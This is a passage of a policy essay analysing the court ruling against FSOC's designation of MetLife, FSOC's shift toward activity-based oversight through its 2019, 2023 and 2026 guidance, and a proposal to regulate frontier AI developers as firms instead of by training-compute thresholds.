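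Four finance professors at New York University supported FSOC on appeal. In *Brief of Professors Viral V. Acharya, Robert Engle, Thomas Philippon*, Acharya, Engle and colleagues (2016) argued that a probability of distress would be of no use. If a large firm gets into trouble while the rest of the system is healthy, competitors with ready capital take over its role. The firm may instead get into trouble during a general crisis, but nobody can forecast those, because people who saw a crisis coming next year would either prevent it or react immediately and bring it on now. The professors thought it more sensible to imagine a bad scenario and study its consequences, as regulators do in a stress test.

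This argument is persuasive against a demand for a probability, but much less so against a demand for some assessment of fragility, because the professors' own measure of systemic risk, SRISK, includes one. SRISK uses a firm's size, its leverage and the equity it would lose under stress to estimate how much capital it would have to raise to function normally in a crisis. By this measure, American insurers accounted for 25% to 30% of the financial sector's systemic risk in the years after the financial crisis, compared with 22% to 23% of its assets. Acharya and colleagues took no position on whether FSOC had explained itself adequately, which was the question the judge had decided.

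### Gross exposures and actual losses

The judge also required FSOC to follow the guidance's definition of a threat and its test of material impairment for the exposure channel. FSOC estimated that capital market exposures to MetLife totaled $183 billion. That estimate did not deduct the collateral that counterparties held or the money they could expect to recover. MetLife complained that the omitted collateral alone was worth $48.7 billion.

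Collyer found that FSOC had added up exposures and then assumed that the resulting losses, whatever their size, would damage the economy. "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," she wrote. FSOC repeatedly said that the holders of some claim on MetLife "could sustain losses", but it never projected how large the losses would be, which institutions would have to shrink in response, or how markets would become unstable.

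A regulator who knows only the gross exposure to a company cannot tell whether its counterparties could absorb the losses if it failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company fails when its counterparties have $40 billion at stake and hold collateral for half of it. After selling the collateral, they are still owed $20 billion. If they eventually recover 60% of that, they lose $8 billion, a fifth of the gross exposure. If ten banks with $100 billion of equity each shared this loss equally, each would lose 0.8% of its equity. The same loss would wipe out a single lender with $6 billion of equity.

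FSOC ignored collateral because selling it can also do harm, by lowering the price of assets that others hold. In the example, the counterparties would sell $20 billion of securities. If this lowered the price by 5%, and other investors held $200 billion of the same securities, those investors would lose $10 billion, more than the counterparties themselves would lose. FSOC's concern was therefore real, but as Collyer observed, this harm occurs through the asset liquidation channel, so it is a poor reason for leaving the exposure figure uncorrected. Mizer and colleagues answered that MetLife might default or its counterparties might sell their collateral, and that either could destabilize markets. That is true, but collateral that fully protects a lender cannot also be counted as that lender's loss.

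The government replied more broadly that the judge had asked FSOC to predict the course of an imaginary crisis. The largest American insurers to have failed had less than $15 billion of assets and fewer than 500,000 policyholders, while MetLife had $816 billion and 90 million, so past recovery rates might be a poor guide to a MetLife failure. In places, FSOC had also done more than add up exposures. It found that up to 65 money market funds could fall below their usual $1 share price if MetLife defaulted on its funding agreements, a form of insurer debt. FSOC maintained that even MetLife's own estimate of its capital market exposures, $90 billion, was enough to justify designation. The government's lawyers described that sum as direct losses equal to about half a percent of American GDP.

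MetLife pointed out that the $90 billion was also an exposure, not a loss. It had given FSOC evidence that no bank or insurer that regulators class as globally important would lose more than 2% of its equity if MetLife became insolvent. The largest exposure of any such bank, after corrections, was $3.2 billion. Bank of America had recently agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle mortgage claims and had not fallen into distress. Four months before the designation, the Securities and Exchange Commission had adopted new rules that barred money market funds for institutions from promising a stable $1 price.

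MetLife has the stronger argument about exposures. Direct losses do understate the harm in a panic, as Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress about AIG. But FSOC's own test required material impairment, which a gross total of exposures does not establish. The government compared the $90 billion with the $50 billion in assets at which a bank holding company then automatically came under stricter rules. That comparison does not help its case, because the first figure measures what others had at stake in MetLife and the second measures the size of a bank holding company.

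The ruling is weaker on asset liquidation. FSOC had modeled the sales that MetLife might have to make with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. FSOC assumed that MetLife would sell its assets in random order. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman, working for MetLife, assumed that the company would sell its most liquid assets first, and found that it could raise the cash without disrupting markets even if every policyholder who could cash out did so. MetLife argued that no competent management would sell at random. Collyer discussed neither model. She criticized this part of FSOC's analysis only on the point about collateral, so an appeals court could reasonably have wanted to hear more. MetLife answered that because FSOC had described no single consideration as decisive, an error in one part undid the whole designation.

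She also suggested in passing that FSOC's method might have fitted the second legal standard in section 113, which concerns the nature and mix of a company's activities. She wrote that an analysis of how closely a company is tied to others is "entirely consistent" with that standard. FSOC had relied only on the distress standard, though Woodall had urged it in his dissent to consider the second.

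### *Michigan v. EPA* and the cost of designation

FSOC refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, because the Dodd-Frank Act does not list cost among the factors for designation. The judge ruled that FSOC had to consider it, relying on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Michigan v. EPA*.

That case concerned a section of the Clean Air Act under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may regulate power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA estimated that its rule would cost about $9.6 billion a year, but treated cost as irrelevant to the decision to regulate. The Supreme Court held that this was unreasonable because "appropriate" naturally covers all the relevant factors, and a regulation that does significantly more harm than good is not appropriate. The Court also rejected the defense that the EPA would consider cost later, when it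 set the limits. The EPA had called cost irrelevant, and a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time.

Section 113 is worded differently. It lists ten factors and then adds "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate", so *Michigan* applied only if cost was related to risk. Collyer reasoned that it was, since billions of dollars in new costs could make MetLife more vulnerable to distress. MetLife had made this argument, and FSOC had never responded to it.

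This is the strongest of the government's three answers on appeal. Mizer and colleagues noted that none of the ten factors concerns the effects of designation on the company, and that Congress had told regulators to weigh costs in other parts of the same act. They also relied on the word "deems". In Webster v. Doe (1988), a case about the CIA director's power to dismiss employees, the Supreme Court had treated that verb as a sign that Congress was leaving the judgment to the official. The judge did not explain why the word meant less in MetLife's case. The argument would still hold after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, because it concerns discretion that Congress expressly granted.

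MetLife had a fair reply to part of this, since the Clean Air Act also mentions cost in other sections and the Supreme Court had still required the EPA to consider it. But the judge's conclusion that cost was "risk-related" depended on her ruling on vulnerability. If FSOC does not have to assess how fragile a company is, a cost that makes the company more fragile matters much less to the decision. If the appeals court had reversed her on vulnerability, it would probably have reversed her on cost too.

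FSOC would still have failed to answer MetLife's warning that designation might make it weaker, the opposite of what Congress intended. FSOC owed MetLife some response, though a short one might have been enough. It could have said, for example, that capital and liquidity rules exist to make companies sturdier and that the Federal Reserve could adapt them to insurers. It could also have postponed the question because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules for insurers, the first of which were proposed in June 2016, a year and a half after the designation. Instead, FSOC had said that cost did not matter.

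Costs are also hard to define. MetLife's chief executive told FSOC at its hearing in November 2014 that the company had hired a firm to study whether MetLife should break up if designated. In January 2016, MetLife announced that it would separate most of its American retail insurance business, partly because of the designation. MetLife presented this as proof of harm, while FSOC treated GE Capital's much larger sales as proof that designation worked. Acharya and colleagues argued that MetLife's estimate of billions of dollars in costs assumed it was entitled to its existing returns, which were higher because investors expected a government rescue. Losing that advantage hurts shareholders but is not a cost to the country.

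The professors also thought that cost-benefit analysis fails when nobody can estimate how likely the benefits are, but that goes too far. Suppose, again with invented figures, that designation costs $1 billion a year and a crisis would cost $2 trillion. Designation then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a crisis by more than 0.05 percentage points a year. Nobody can measure so small a change, but FSOC's members could at least have discussed whether it was plausible, and a court could have seen that they had considered it.

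Schwarcz and Zaring read the ruling as requiring a quantified cost-benefit analysis before each designation. On appeal, MetLife said that it did not want such an analysis and that the judge had not required one. It said FSOC only had to consider the consequences of its decision. MetLife's reading fits the opinion better, because the judge objected that FSOC had refused to consider cost at all, and she did not prescribe a method for considering it.

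### Designation as a deterrent

Schwarcz and Zaring, who had both signed briefs supporting FSOC in the district court, make the fullest scholarly case against the judge's decision. They defend designation as a threat that deters companies from taking risks. FSOC's discretion is useful for this purpose, they argue, because a company that knew exactly what would get it designated could take every other risk without being designated. In their view, critics ask for formulas and estimates because they assume that FSOC's job is to identify dangerous companies accurately and consistently.

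Schwarcz and Zaring borrow from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein the idea that regulators should err on the side of caution when they lack information about how likely or how large a risk is, or when the worst case is extremely bad. They think that financial crises outside banking meet both conditions. To prevent abuse, they would rely on FSOC's varied membership, voting rules and reviews, and on political pressure, rather than on close judicial scrutiny or a cost-benefit test.

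They concede that a power to surprise and penalize companies sounds arbitrary at first. The larger problem is that Congress wrote a different test in Section 113, which is whether a particular company could pose a threat. FSOC defended its decision as a finding about MetLife, never as a warning to others, and a court has to judge the reasons the agency gave.

Deterrence also works better when companies know what to avoid. GE Capital could see from FSOC's explanation that its commercial paper was a problem, and the company nearly eliminated it. A tally of gross exposures gives companies poor guidance by comparison. If MetLife had posted more collateral, its trading partners would have stood to lose less, but the tally would not have changed. The rulings on vulnerability and losses would therefore have weakened deterrence little, and might have strengthened it. The ruling on cost is harder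 to reconcile with the theory. The threat of designation works only if designation is expensive, so a court that counts the expense against FSOC weakens the threat.

### The arguments that the judge did not reach

MetLife asked the appeals court to uphold its victory on several other grounds, including that FSOC should have considered activity-based rules for the whole insurance industry. FSOC had refused, saying that it had already chosen to evaluate MetLife as a company and that the statute did not require an industry-wide analysis. MetLife called this circular and noted that FSOC was then studying asset managers by activity, although some of them managed far more money than MetLife owned. A better answer would have been that FSOC had only advisory power over activities, so a council that thought MetLife dangerous had reason to prefer designation.

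A second argument concerned state regulators. As with AIG, FSOC's account of a forced sale depended heavily on a run by policyholders, and FSOC assumed that a state order suspending withdrawals might frighten other insurers' customers. NAIC (2016), the national association of state insurance commissioners, argued in a brief for MetLife that FSOC had not properly weighed the states' tools, including such orders and the early warnings that capital requirements provide. MetLife cited a study finding that regulators had suspended withdrawals in most past insurer failures without starting a wider panic, though those failures involved far smaller companies. MetLife also reasonably asked why FSOC thought a suspension dangerous at an insurer when federal regulators had just approved suspensions as a way to calm money market funds.

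MetLife's last argument was that the process was unconstitutional because the same officials and staff had written the rules, investigated the company, proposed its designation and ruled on its objections. They had also refused to show MetLife the full record or the confidential versions of the AIG and Prudential decisions, the only precedents for insurers.

*Academic Experts in Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (2016) lists six organizations that supported MetLife, including the American Council of Life Insurers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds. The funds had their own interest in the outcome because FSOC had also been studying their industry.

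### How the appeal ended

Collyer first issued her opinion under seal because the case file contained confidential business information. Better Markets, an advocacy group that favors stricter financial regulation, called on the court to explain the secrecy. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported the release of the opinion on April 7. The government appealed the next day. Karen Shaw Petrou, a financial policy analyst quoted in American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council*, thought the description of FSOC's process "so damning as to undermine the entire framework's credibility".

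The appeals court never decided whether the judge was right. The two sides had filed their main briefs by August 2016, before that year's presidential election. The new administration settled the case in January 2018, according to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. MetLife stayed free of the stricter rules.

The same article lists a 2017 reversal by the appeals court (865 F.3d 661). That decision concerned a separate order of May 25, 2016, about Better Markets' attempt to open the sealed parts of the court record. It left the ruling on the designation in place, so the government still had an appeal to settle five months later. Collyer's opinion therefore remains the only court ruling on any of FSOC's four designations, and as the decision of a single district judge it does not bind other courts.

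## The turn to activity-based oversight, from money market funds to the 2026 proposal

FSOC has not designated a nonbank financial company since MetLife. Its other power, under section 120, lets it recommend that existing regulators set new standards for an activity. It has tried to use that power formally only once, on money market funds, in an effort that began more than two years before it designated MetLife.

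### Money market funds

A money market fund buys short-term debt from governments, banks and companies, and its investors can withdraw on any business day. Funds traditionally kept their share price at exactly $1 by rounding to the nearest cent, which rewards investors who leave first when the holdings lose value. Suppose a fund has 10 billion shares and holdings worth $9.96 billion, or 99.6 cents a share. If investors redeem 4 billion shares at $1 each, the other 6 billion are backed by $5.96 billion, or 99.3 cents each. That rounds to 99 cents, and the fund "breaks the buck". The Reserve Primary Fund broke the buck in September 2008 because it held Lehman Brothers debt. Investors then rushed to withdraw from similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed their shares.

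The SEC regulates money market funds. In August 2012 its chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a plan to tighten the rules because three of the five commissioners would not support it. That November, FSOC published three options for public comment. Under the first, funds would let their share price float with the value of their holdings. Under the second, they would keep the $1 price but hold a capital buffer of up to 1% and delay the last 3% of a large investor's withdrawal for 30 days. Under the third, they would hold a 3% buffer alongside other safeguards.

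Kress and colleagues counted this in 2019 as the only time FSOC had used its activity-based authority. FSOC never issued a final recommendation, so the SEC never had to adopt the standards or explain in writing why it would not. The pressure still had some effect. In July 2014 the SEC adopted its own rules, which Kress and colleagues describe as less aggressive than FSOC's options. Only institutional funds that held corporate or municipal debt had to let their share price float, and no fund had to hold a capital buffer. Funds other than government funds could charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2%, or halt withdrawals for up to ten business days, if the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total.

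In two weeks in March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional prime funds, which hold mostly bank and corporate debt. The 30% liquidity line probably made this worse, because an investor who expected a fund to cross it had a reason to leave before the fund could charge a fee or halt withdrawals. Later research found that money left fastest from the funds closest to the line. No fund used either measure. The Federal Reserve set up an emergency lending program to support the funds, as it had in 2008. FSOC issued a statement on reform in June 2021. In July 2023 the SEC removed the provision allowing halts, cut the link between fees and the 30% line, and required funds to hold more liquid assets.

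By the test that Borio and colleagues propose, an activity-based rule suited the problem better than designation. The 2020 run spread across many funds although none of their sponsors was failing, and designating one large sponsor would have left the other funds as they were. The 2014 rules also did some good. By the time they took full effect in October 2016, investors had moved about $1 trillion from prime funds to funds that hold government debt, which took in money during the 2020 run. But the SEC chose a bad trigger for its fees and halts, and FSOC could do little about it except issue another statement. More than ten years passed between FSOC's proposal and the SEC's fix.

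### Asset managers and global insurers

FSOC also looked at asset managers, which invest other people's money through mutual funds and similar products. In 2013 the Office of Financial Research, the Treasury office that supplies FSOC with data and analysis, published a study of the industry, and many managers feared that designations would follow. In July 2014 FSOC told its staff to focus on the industry's products and activities instead of individual firms. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and asset managers, has since said that its members actively opposed the designation of managers and funds, as well as "bank-style prudential regulation" of their business.

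Apart from the lobbying, there was a good argument for treating managers differently. The largest, BlackRock, managed more than $4 trillion in 2014, but the money belonged to its clients, who would bear any losses. If a manager fails, another can usually take over its funds. Section 113 requires FSOC to consider how far a company manages assets rather than owning them. The funds pose the greater danger, because many let investors withdraw daily while holding bonds that take much longer to sell. This is common across the industry, so a rule for all such funds makes more sense than a rule for one manager. MetLife, by contrast, owed its customers money from its own balance sheet, which answers its complaint that FSOC designated an insurer while taking an activity-based approach to managers.

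The activity-based rules that followed were modest. In 2016 the SEC required open-end funds to run liquidity management programs and limited their illiquid investments to 15% of net assets. Investors still withdrew record amounts from bond funds in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve calmed the market partly by promising to buy corporate bonds for the first time.

In 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, began publishing a list of global systemically important insurers, which it later abandoned. The first list had nine insurers, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential. Kress and colleagues describe the list as a parallel to FSOC's designations. In November 2017 the FSB said it would not update the list that year, citing work on an activity-based approach to insurance.

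The International Association of Insurance Supervisors finished that work in November 2019 and called the result the "holistic framework". Supervisors apply a common set of tools across the sector in proportion to the risk. These include enterprise risk management, liquidity planning and crisis preparation. The association also runs a yearly exercise to look for risks building up across the industry and at individual large insurers. The FSB suspended its list when the framework came in and abandoned the list in December 2022.

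The framework is less of a switch to activity-based regulation than it seems. It still involves collecting data on individual insurers, and its liquidity planning covers an insurer's whole business, so much of it is entity-based by the definition of Borio and colleagues. The regulators gave up the public list and the extra capital and planning requirements for insurers on it. The association cannot compel its members to act on its findings, so its position is much like FSOC's under section 120.

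### The 2019, 2023 and 2026 guidance

In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) made this change by revising its guidance on how it would use section 113, while the section itself stayed the same. A Treasury report of November 2017 recommended putting activities first and weighing costs before any designation. In December 2019, FSOC replaced its 2012 guidance along those lines. Of 26 comment letters, 20 generally supported the change. After an election and a change of members, FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed what the council now called "inappropriate prerequisites" to designation. In March 2026, after another change of government, FSOC proposed to bring most of them back.

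| | December 2019 | November 2023 | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order of steps** | Activity-based measures first; designation only if they are not enough | No fixed order | Activity-based measures first, with a new written request to regulators |
| **Likelihood of distress** | FSOC assesses it | FSOC does not assess it | FSOC assesses it, but need not find distress reasonably likely |
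| **Costs and benefits** | Benefits must justify costs | No such analysis | Benefits must justify costs |
| **"Threat" to financial stability** | Could inflict "severe damage" on the economy | Could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for economic activity | Could inflict "severe damage" on the economy |
| **Off-ramp before designation** | FSOC tells the company early what worries it | The same, but FSOC gives no advice and does not wait | FSOC identifies possible fixes and generally expects them within 180 days |

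Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would first monitor markets for products, activities or practices that could cause trouble. It would assess what might trigger the trouble, how it might spread, how it would affect the financial system, and whether it could significantly damage the wider economy. FSOC would then work with existing regulators. It expects most of this work to be informal and nonpublic, which will make it hard for outsiders to judge whether this first step achieved anything.

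If informal contact is not enough, FSOC could write to a regulator and ask what it proposes to do by a set date, or make a public recommendation under section 120. A recommendation would have to fit the agency's legal mandate. If the agency would not analyze costs and benefits, FSOC would do so itself. The proposal would make designation harder without strengthening the activity-based power.

FSOC would normally consider a company only after this. It would notify the company at least 60 days before voting on an in-depth review. Americans for Financial Reform (2021), a coalition that favors stricter regulation, noted that Janet Yellen, Ben Bernanke, Jacob Lew and Timothy Geithner, who had all led the Treasury or the Federal Reserve, opposed the similar 2019 process when FSOC proposed it. FSOC reported in 2023 that the four had estimated a designation under that process could take six years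 or more.

That estimate came from opponents, but the money market fund episode makes it plausible. FSOC published its options in November 2012, and the SEC's rules took full effect almost four years later, in October 2016. The proposal concedes that this order "may delay efforts to address a potential threat" for which designation would work better. FSOC would keep its emergency power to skip the usual notice and hearing, but the capital and liquidity rules meant to prevent an emergency would come only after the designation.

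**Likelihood of distress.** The judge in the MetLife case read FSOC's guidance as requiring it to assess a company's vulnerability. After the ruling, FSOC could either make that assessment or change the guidance, and it has now tried both.

In 2023 FSOC argued that nobody can predict a firm's distress years in advance. Lehman Brothers reported $28 billion of shareholder equity on September 10, 2008, and filed for bankruptcy five days later. Moody's estimate of Lehman's chance of default had passed 5% only that June, and its estimate for AIG stayed below 5% until the day of the rescue. FSOC also feared that a designation based partly on the likelihood of failure would prompt creditors to run.

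The evidence against relying on a default probability is strong, but the evidence against looking at fragility is much weaker. AIG's short-term debt at the end of 2007 was well above the level that FSOC later chose as a warning sign. The 2026 proposal reflects this difference. FSOC would assume that markets are already under stress and look at leverage, short-term funding and similar weaknesses, without having to conclude that distress is reasonably likely. FSOC left out a similar analysis in MetLife's case. Because FSOC publishes its reasons for each designation, they could still set off a run, but it could reduce that danger by describing a company's weaknesses without attaching a probability to them.

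In 2023 FSOC repeated its argument from the MetLife case that cost is not among the factors in section 113. It added that nobody can know the costs when it decides on a designation, because the Federal Reserve writes the company's standards afterwards. Judge Collyer's ruling on cost did not prevent FSOC from taking this position. She had refused in February 2018 to vacate her ruling on the MetLife designation, but MetLife had agreed in the settlement not to treat the part on cost as decided in any later dispute with FSOC.

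Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would estimate the costs of designation to the company and to the wider economy. For a company that does bank-like business, it might base the estimate on the cost of the rules for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion of assets. FSOC would count the loss of any "too big to fail" subsidy as a benefit to the economy, and it could use SRISK to measure the gain in stability. Acharya and his colleagues had argued for the same treatment of the subsidy in their brief on MetLife's appeal.

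A commenter in 2023 cited an estimate that designation would have cost AIG $100 million to $150 million a year in compliance, but nobody can put a similar figure on the main benefit, a slightly lower chance of a crisis. The outcome depends on how FSOC weighs the two. The proposal lets FSOC consider benefits that it cannot quantify, so an honest analysis need not block a designation. But a council that does not want to designate anyone could use the same uncertainty to justify doing nothing.

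The 2012 guidance defined a threat to financial stability as one that could do "significant" damage to the economy, and the 2019 guidance raised this to "severe". FSOC said in 2023 that the higher bar was inconsistent with the law's test of whether a company "could" pose a threat, since the severity of a crisis may become clear only when it is too late to prevent it. None of the versions sets a numerical threshold for the damage.

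The 2026 proposal distinguishes a "risk", which would involve significant damage and starts the activity-based process, from a "threat", which would involve severe damage and justifies designation. FSOC reasons that Congress used different words in sections 112 and 113 and so must have meant different things. Section 112 weakens that argument, because it also describes FSOC's duty to place nonbank companies under supervision, and there it refers to companies that "may pose risks".

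The two thresholds would also leave a gap. If FSOC found that one company could do significant but not severe damage, it could ask the company's regulator to act. If the regulator refused, FSOC would have no stronger power to use.

All three versions offer an off-ramp, in which FSOC talks to the company during the preliminary review so that the company can fix a problem and avoid designation. The versions differ over how much FSOC helps and how long it waits. In 2023 FSOC said that it did not expect to advise companies on what to do, to delay while they considered changes, or to hold back because of promises they had not yet kept. The 2026 proposal would have FSOC identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and generally expect the risk to be gone within 180 days, not counting any time that formal procedures require.

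A company could cut its commercial paper in 180 days, but it would struggle to sell a division. GE Capital was still completing its main sales most of a year after announcing them. A new regulation would take longer still, and the allowance for formal procedures means the 180 days may not limit regulators at all. The proposal does not commit FSOC to designating a company that misses the deadline, which weakens the incentive to meet it.

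Under all three versions, if another nonbank financial company buys a majority of a designated company's assets or liabilities, FSOC treats the buyer as designated too, which limits one way around designation. GE Capital's largest sales and spin-offs each fell well short of a majority, so a company that broke itself up in the same way would not pass on its designation.

FSOC calls these documents nonbinding, but they matter in court because a designated company can accuse FSOC of skipping any step it promised to take, as the MetLife case showed. Kress (2019) warned in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that the barriers FSOC had just proposed would make it "exceedingly difficult" for a designation to survive judicial review.

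### Where the proposal stands

FSOC voted unanimously for the proposal on March 25, 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and comments closed on May 14. According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), staff briefed FSOC on the comments at its July 15 meeting, and the council would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". Treasury's account of the next meeting, on September 29, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), lists briefings on markets, household finances and bank supervision but does not mention the guidance. FSOC therefore seems not to have finalized the new guidance by the autumn, and the 2023 guidance stays in force until it does. This makes little practical difference for now, because the members who voted for the proposal are unlikely to designate any firm under the 2023 guidance.

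Congress may write the activities-first order into law. In February 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 3682, which would amend section 113 to require FSOC to find, before proposing a designation, that neither action by other regulators nor a plan from the company would deal with the threat. If the Senate also passes the bill and it becomes law, a future council could no longer drop that order by rewriting its guidance, as FSOC did in 2023. Companies have a fair complaint about such reversals. In a July 2025 letter asking FSOC to restore the 2019 guidance, SIFMA (2025) and other trade associations pointed out that every administration since 2010 had significantly altered the rules.

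An audit published in July 2026 suggests that the guidance has mattered less than either side assumes. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO), which brings together the watchdogs of most FSOC member agencies, examined the period from December 2019 to July 2024. Its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that FSOC's designations committee had not met once, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation. Two other committees continued to monitor risks, and CIGFO suggested changing the charter so that the designations committee need meet only when a company is under in-depth review. Because a new version was on the way, CIGFO did not judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate.

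The 2019 guidance was in force for about four years of that period and the 2023 guidance for its last six months. Yellen, who had signed the letter against the 2019 guidance, chaired FSOC for most of the period. Her council could not have designated a firm quickly under the old guidance, but it did not replace that guidance until November 2023, and its designations committee did not meet in the first six months under the new guidance. The guidance may have discouraged designations, but so did FSOC's own reluctance and perhaps the memory of MetLife.

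### Whether activities should come first

FSOC's economic argument for its 2026 proposal is that some risks arise because firms ignore how their behavior affects others. When many firms follow the same practice, a rule on that practice covers all of them, so business has less reason to move to a lightly regulated competitor. Designation can burden one firm while its rivals sell the same product under lighter rules. Existing regulators also tend to know the products better than FSOC does. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group with members from the finance industry, described designation under the 2019 guidance as "a tool of last resort", for use when other responses are insufficient or impractical and the benefits exceed the costs.

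Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz accept that activity-based rules suit correlated investments and can limit regulatory arbitrage. But they argue that a firm's danger comes from the way its activities combine, as it did at AIG. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers likewise used several kinds of short-term borrowing at once to fund mortgage securities that were slow to sell. They also think a firm can avoid a rule about one activity faster than it can escape supervision of its whole business. And they say that if FSOC prioritizes a power that only lets it make recommendations, it becomes "a glorified think tank".

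FSOC replied to some of these objections in 2019. It expected existing regulators to have the authority to deal with leverage in many cases, and noted that it could still designate companies if they did not. It also argued that an industry-wide rule might discourage arbitrage better than designating a few companies. It said little about gaps between regulators, except that it was confident its members would find and close them. That objection most needed an answer, because most of the companies FSOC had designated were state-regulated insurers.

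The record since then partly supports each side. Kress told the Senate in March 2019 that FSOC had not proposed any activity-based rules in more than two years under Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, even though its leaders preferred that approach. In September 2020, FSOC completed a review of the secondary mortgage market, where investors buy home loans from lenders. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, dominate that market, and the review centered on whether their regulator's proposed capital requirements for them were strong enough. A review of an activity had thus become mainly a review of two firms' capital, much as Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz would have predicted.

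FSOC's advice can lead to regulation, however. FSOC also published reports or statements on climate risk, nonbank finance and digital assets in 2021 and 2022. In its report on digital assets, it asked Congress to regulate stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, and Congress did so in 2025. The crypto industry had also lobbied for such a law, so FSOC's contribution is hard to judge. The link between FSOC's pressure and the SEC's action on money market funds is much clearer.

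The claim that designation distorts competition has barely been tested, because no insurer ever competed under finished standards and GE Capital was already selling its businesses when it received its standards. The $150 million estimate for AIG is about 0.03% of the company's 2016 assets, but it leaves out the cost of extra capital. One commenter told FSOC in 2019 that large firms may have an unfair advantage of their own if lenders expect the government to rescue them.

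The evidence for designation is limited as well, because its clearest success, GE Capital, also had commercial reasons to shrink. Supervising a whole firm does not guarantee that supervisors will act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew that it had funded long-term bonds with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time, but the bank still collapsed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

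This history supports having both powers available and choosing between them according to the risk, as the 2023 guidance allowed. A fixed order is usually defended as a way to spare companies unnecessary rules, but FSOC could do that by explaining each time why an industry-wide rule would not work. A fixed order does the most harm in the case designation was made for, where the danger lies in one company's balance sheet and no existing regulator sees all of it. AFR Education Fund (2026), the research affiliate of Americans for Financial Reform, objected in its comment that the proposed conditions conflict with section 113 and make it unlikely that FSOC will ever designate any company. The conflict with the statute is debatable, since Congress left FSOC wide discretion over when to act. The prediction is easier to accept. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), written for the law firm's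 clients, similarly says the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

To make activity-based regulation work, Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz would create a single financial stability regulator with power over activities across the financial sector. H.R. 3682 would prioritize activity-based regulation without giving anyone that power.

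## The proposal to regulate large AI developers as firms

In July 2025, while FSOC was moving away from designating firms, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that rules for the most capable AI should apply to firms from the start. Ball is a policy analyst who had joined the White House science office by the time the paper appeared, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. They cite Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz on finance. They want a characteristic of the developer, not of the model, to trigger the rules.

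The proposal covers only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. By its count, five to ten American firms produce them. It leaves some role for model-based and use-based rules. Under the proposal, the main job of a law at this stage is to help the public and policymakers learn how large the risks are, because experts still disagree about that.

### SB 1047 and training compute as a trigger

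Their example of model-based regulation is SB 1047, the California bill with the threshold of 10^26 operations. A later amendment added a second threshold, a computing cost of at least $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which a California Assembly analysis of a later bill quotes, he objected to a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

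No research showed that models become dangerous at 10^26 training operations. Most supporters of the bill treated the number as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of a proxy but argue that this one is getting worse. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. The model improved with the computing power it used while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

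Caputo (2025) had reached a similar diagnosis that January in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The paper argues that if progress no longer needs enormous training runs, many more companies may reach the frontier and regulators cannot rely on knowing which few matter, which would also be a problem for the Carnegie proposal.

Later data support the complaint about compute. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one capability score and estimates training compute where it can.

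| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

A threshold of 10^26 would cover only Grok 4, which scored no better than the other two recent models, though the margins of error overlap and Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. A threshold of 10^25 would cover GPT-4 but miss Kimi K2.5, which scored 22 points higher. For comparison, about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5.

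The comparison is a little unfair to compute, since Kimi K2.5 is the newest of the four and developers keep learning to get more from each operation. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, make the narrower claim that, for any fixed amount of computing at the answering stage, a model with more training compute tends to do better. They were commenting on the draft of an expert report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto, and they preferred compute thresholds to thresholds based on the developer. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took a similar view three weeks before the Carnegie paper. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), it cautioned that developer-level thresholds "may inadvertently ignore key players"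 and called training compute perhaps the "most attractive option". Its example of a developer-level property was the number of employees, which is a much weaker measure than research spending because a small staff with a large budget can train a leading model.

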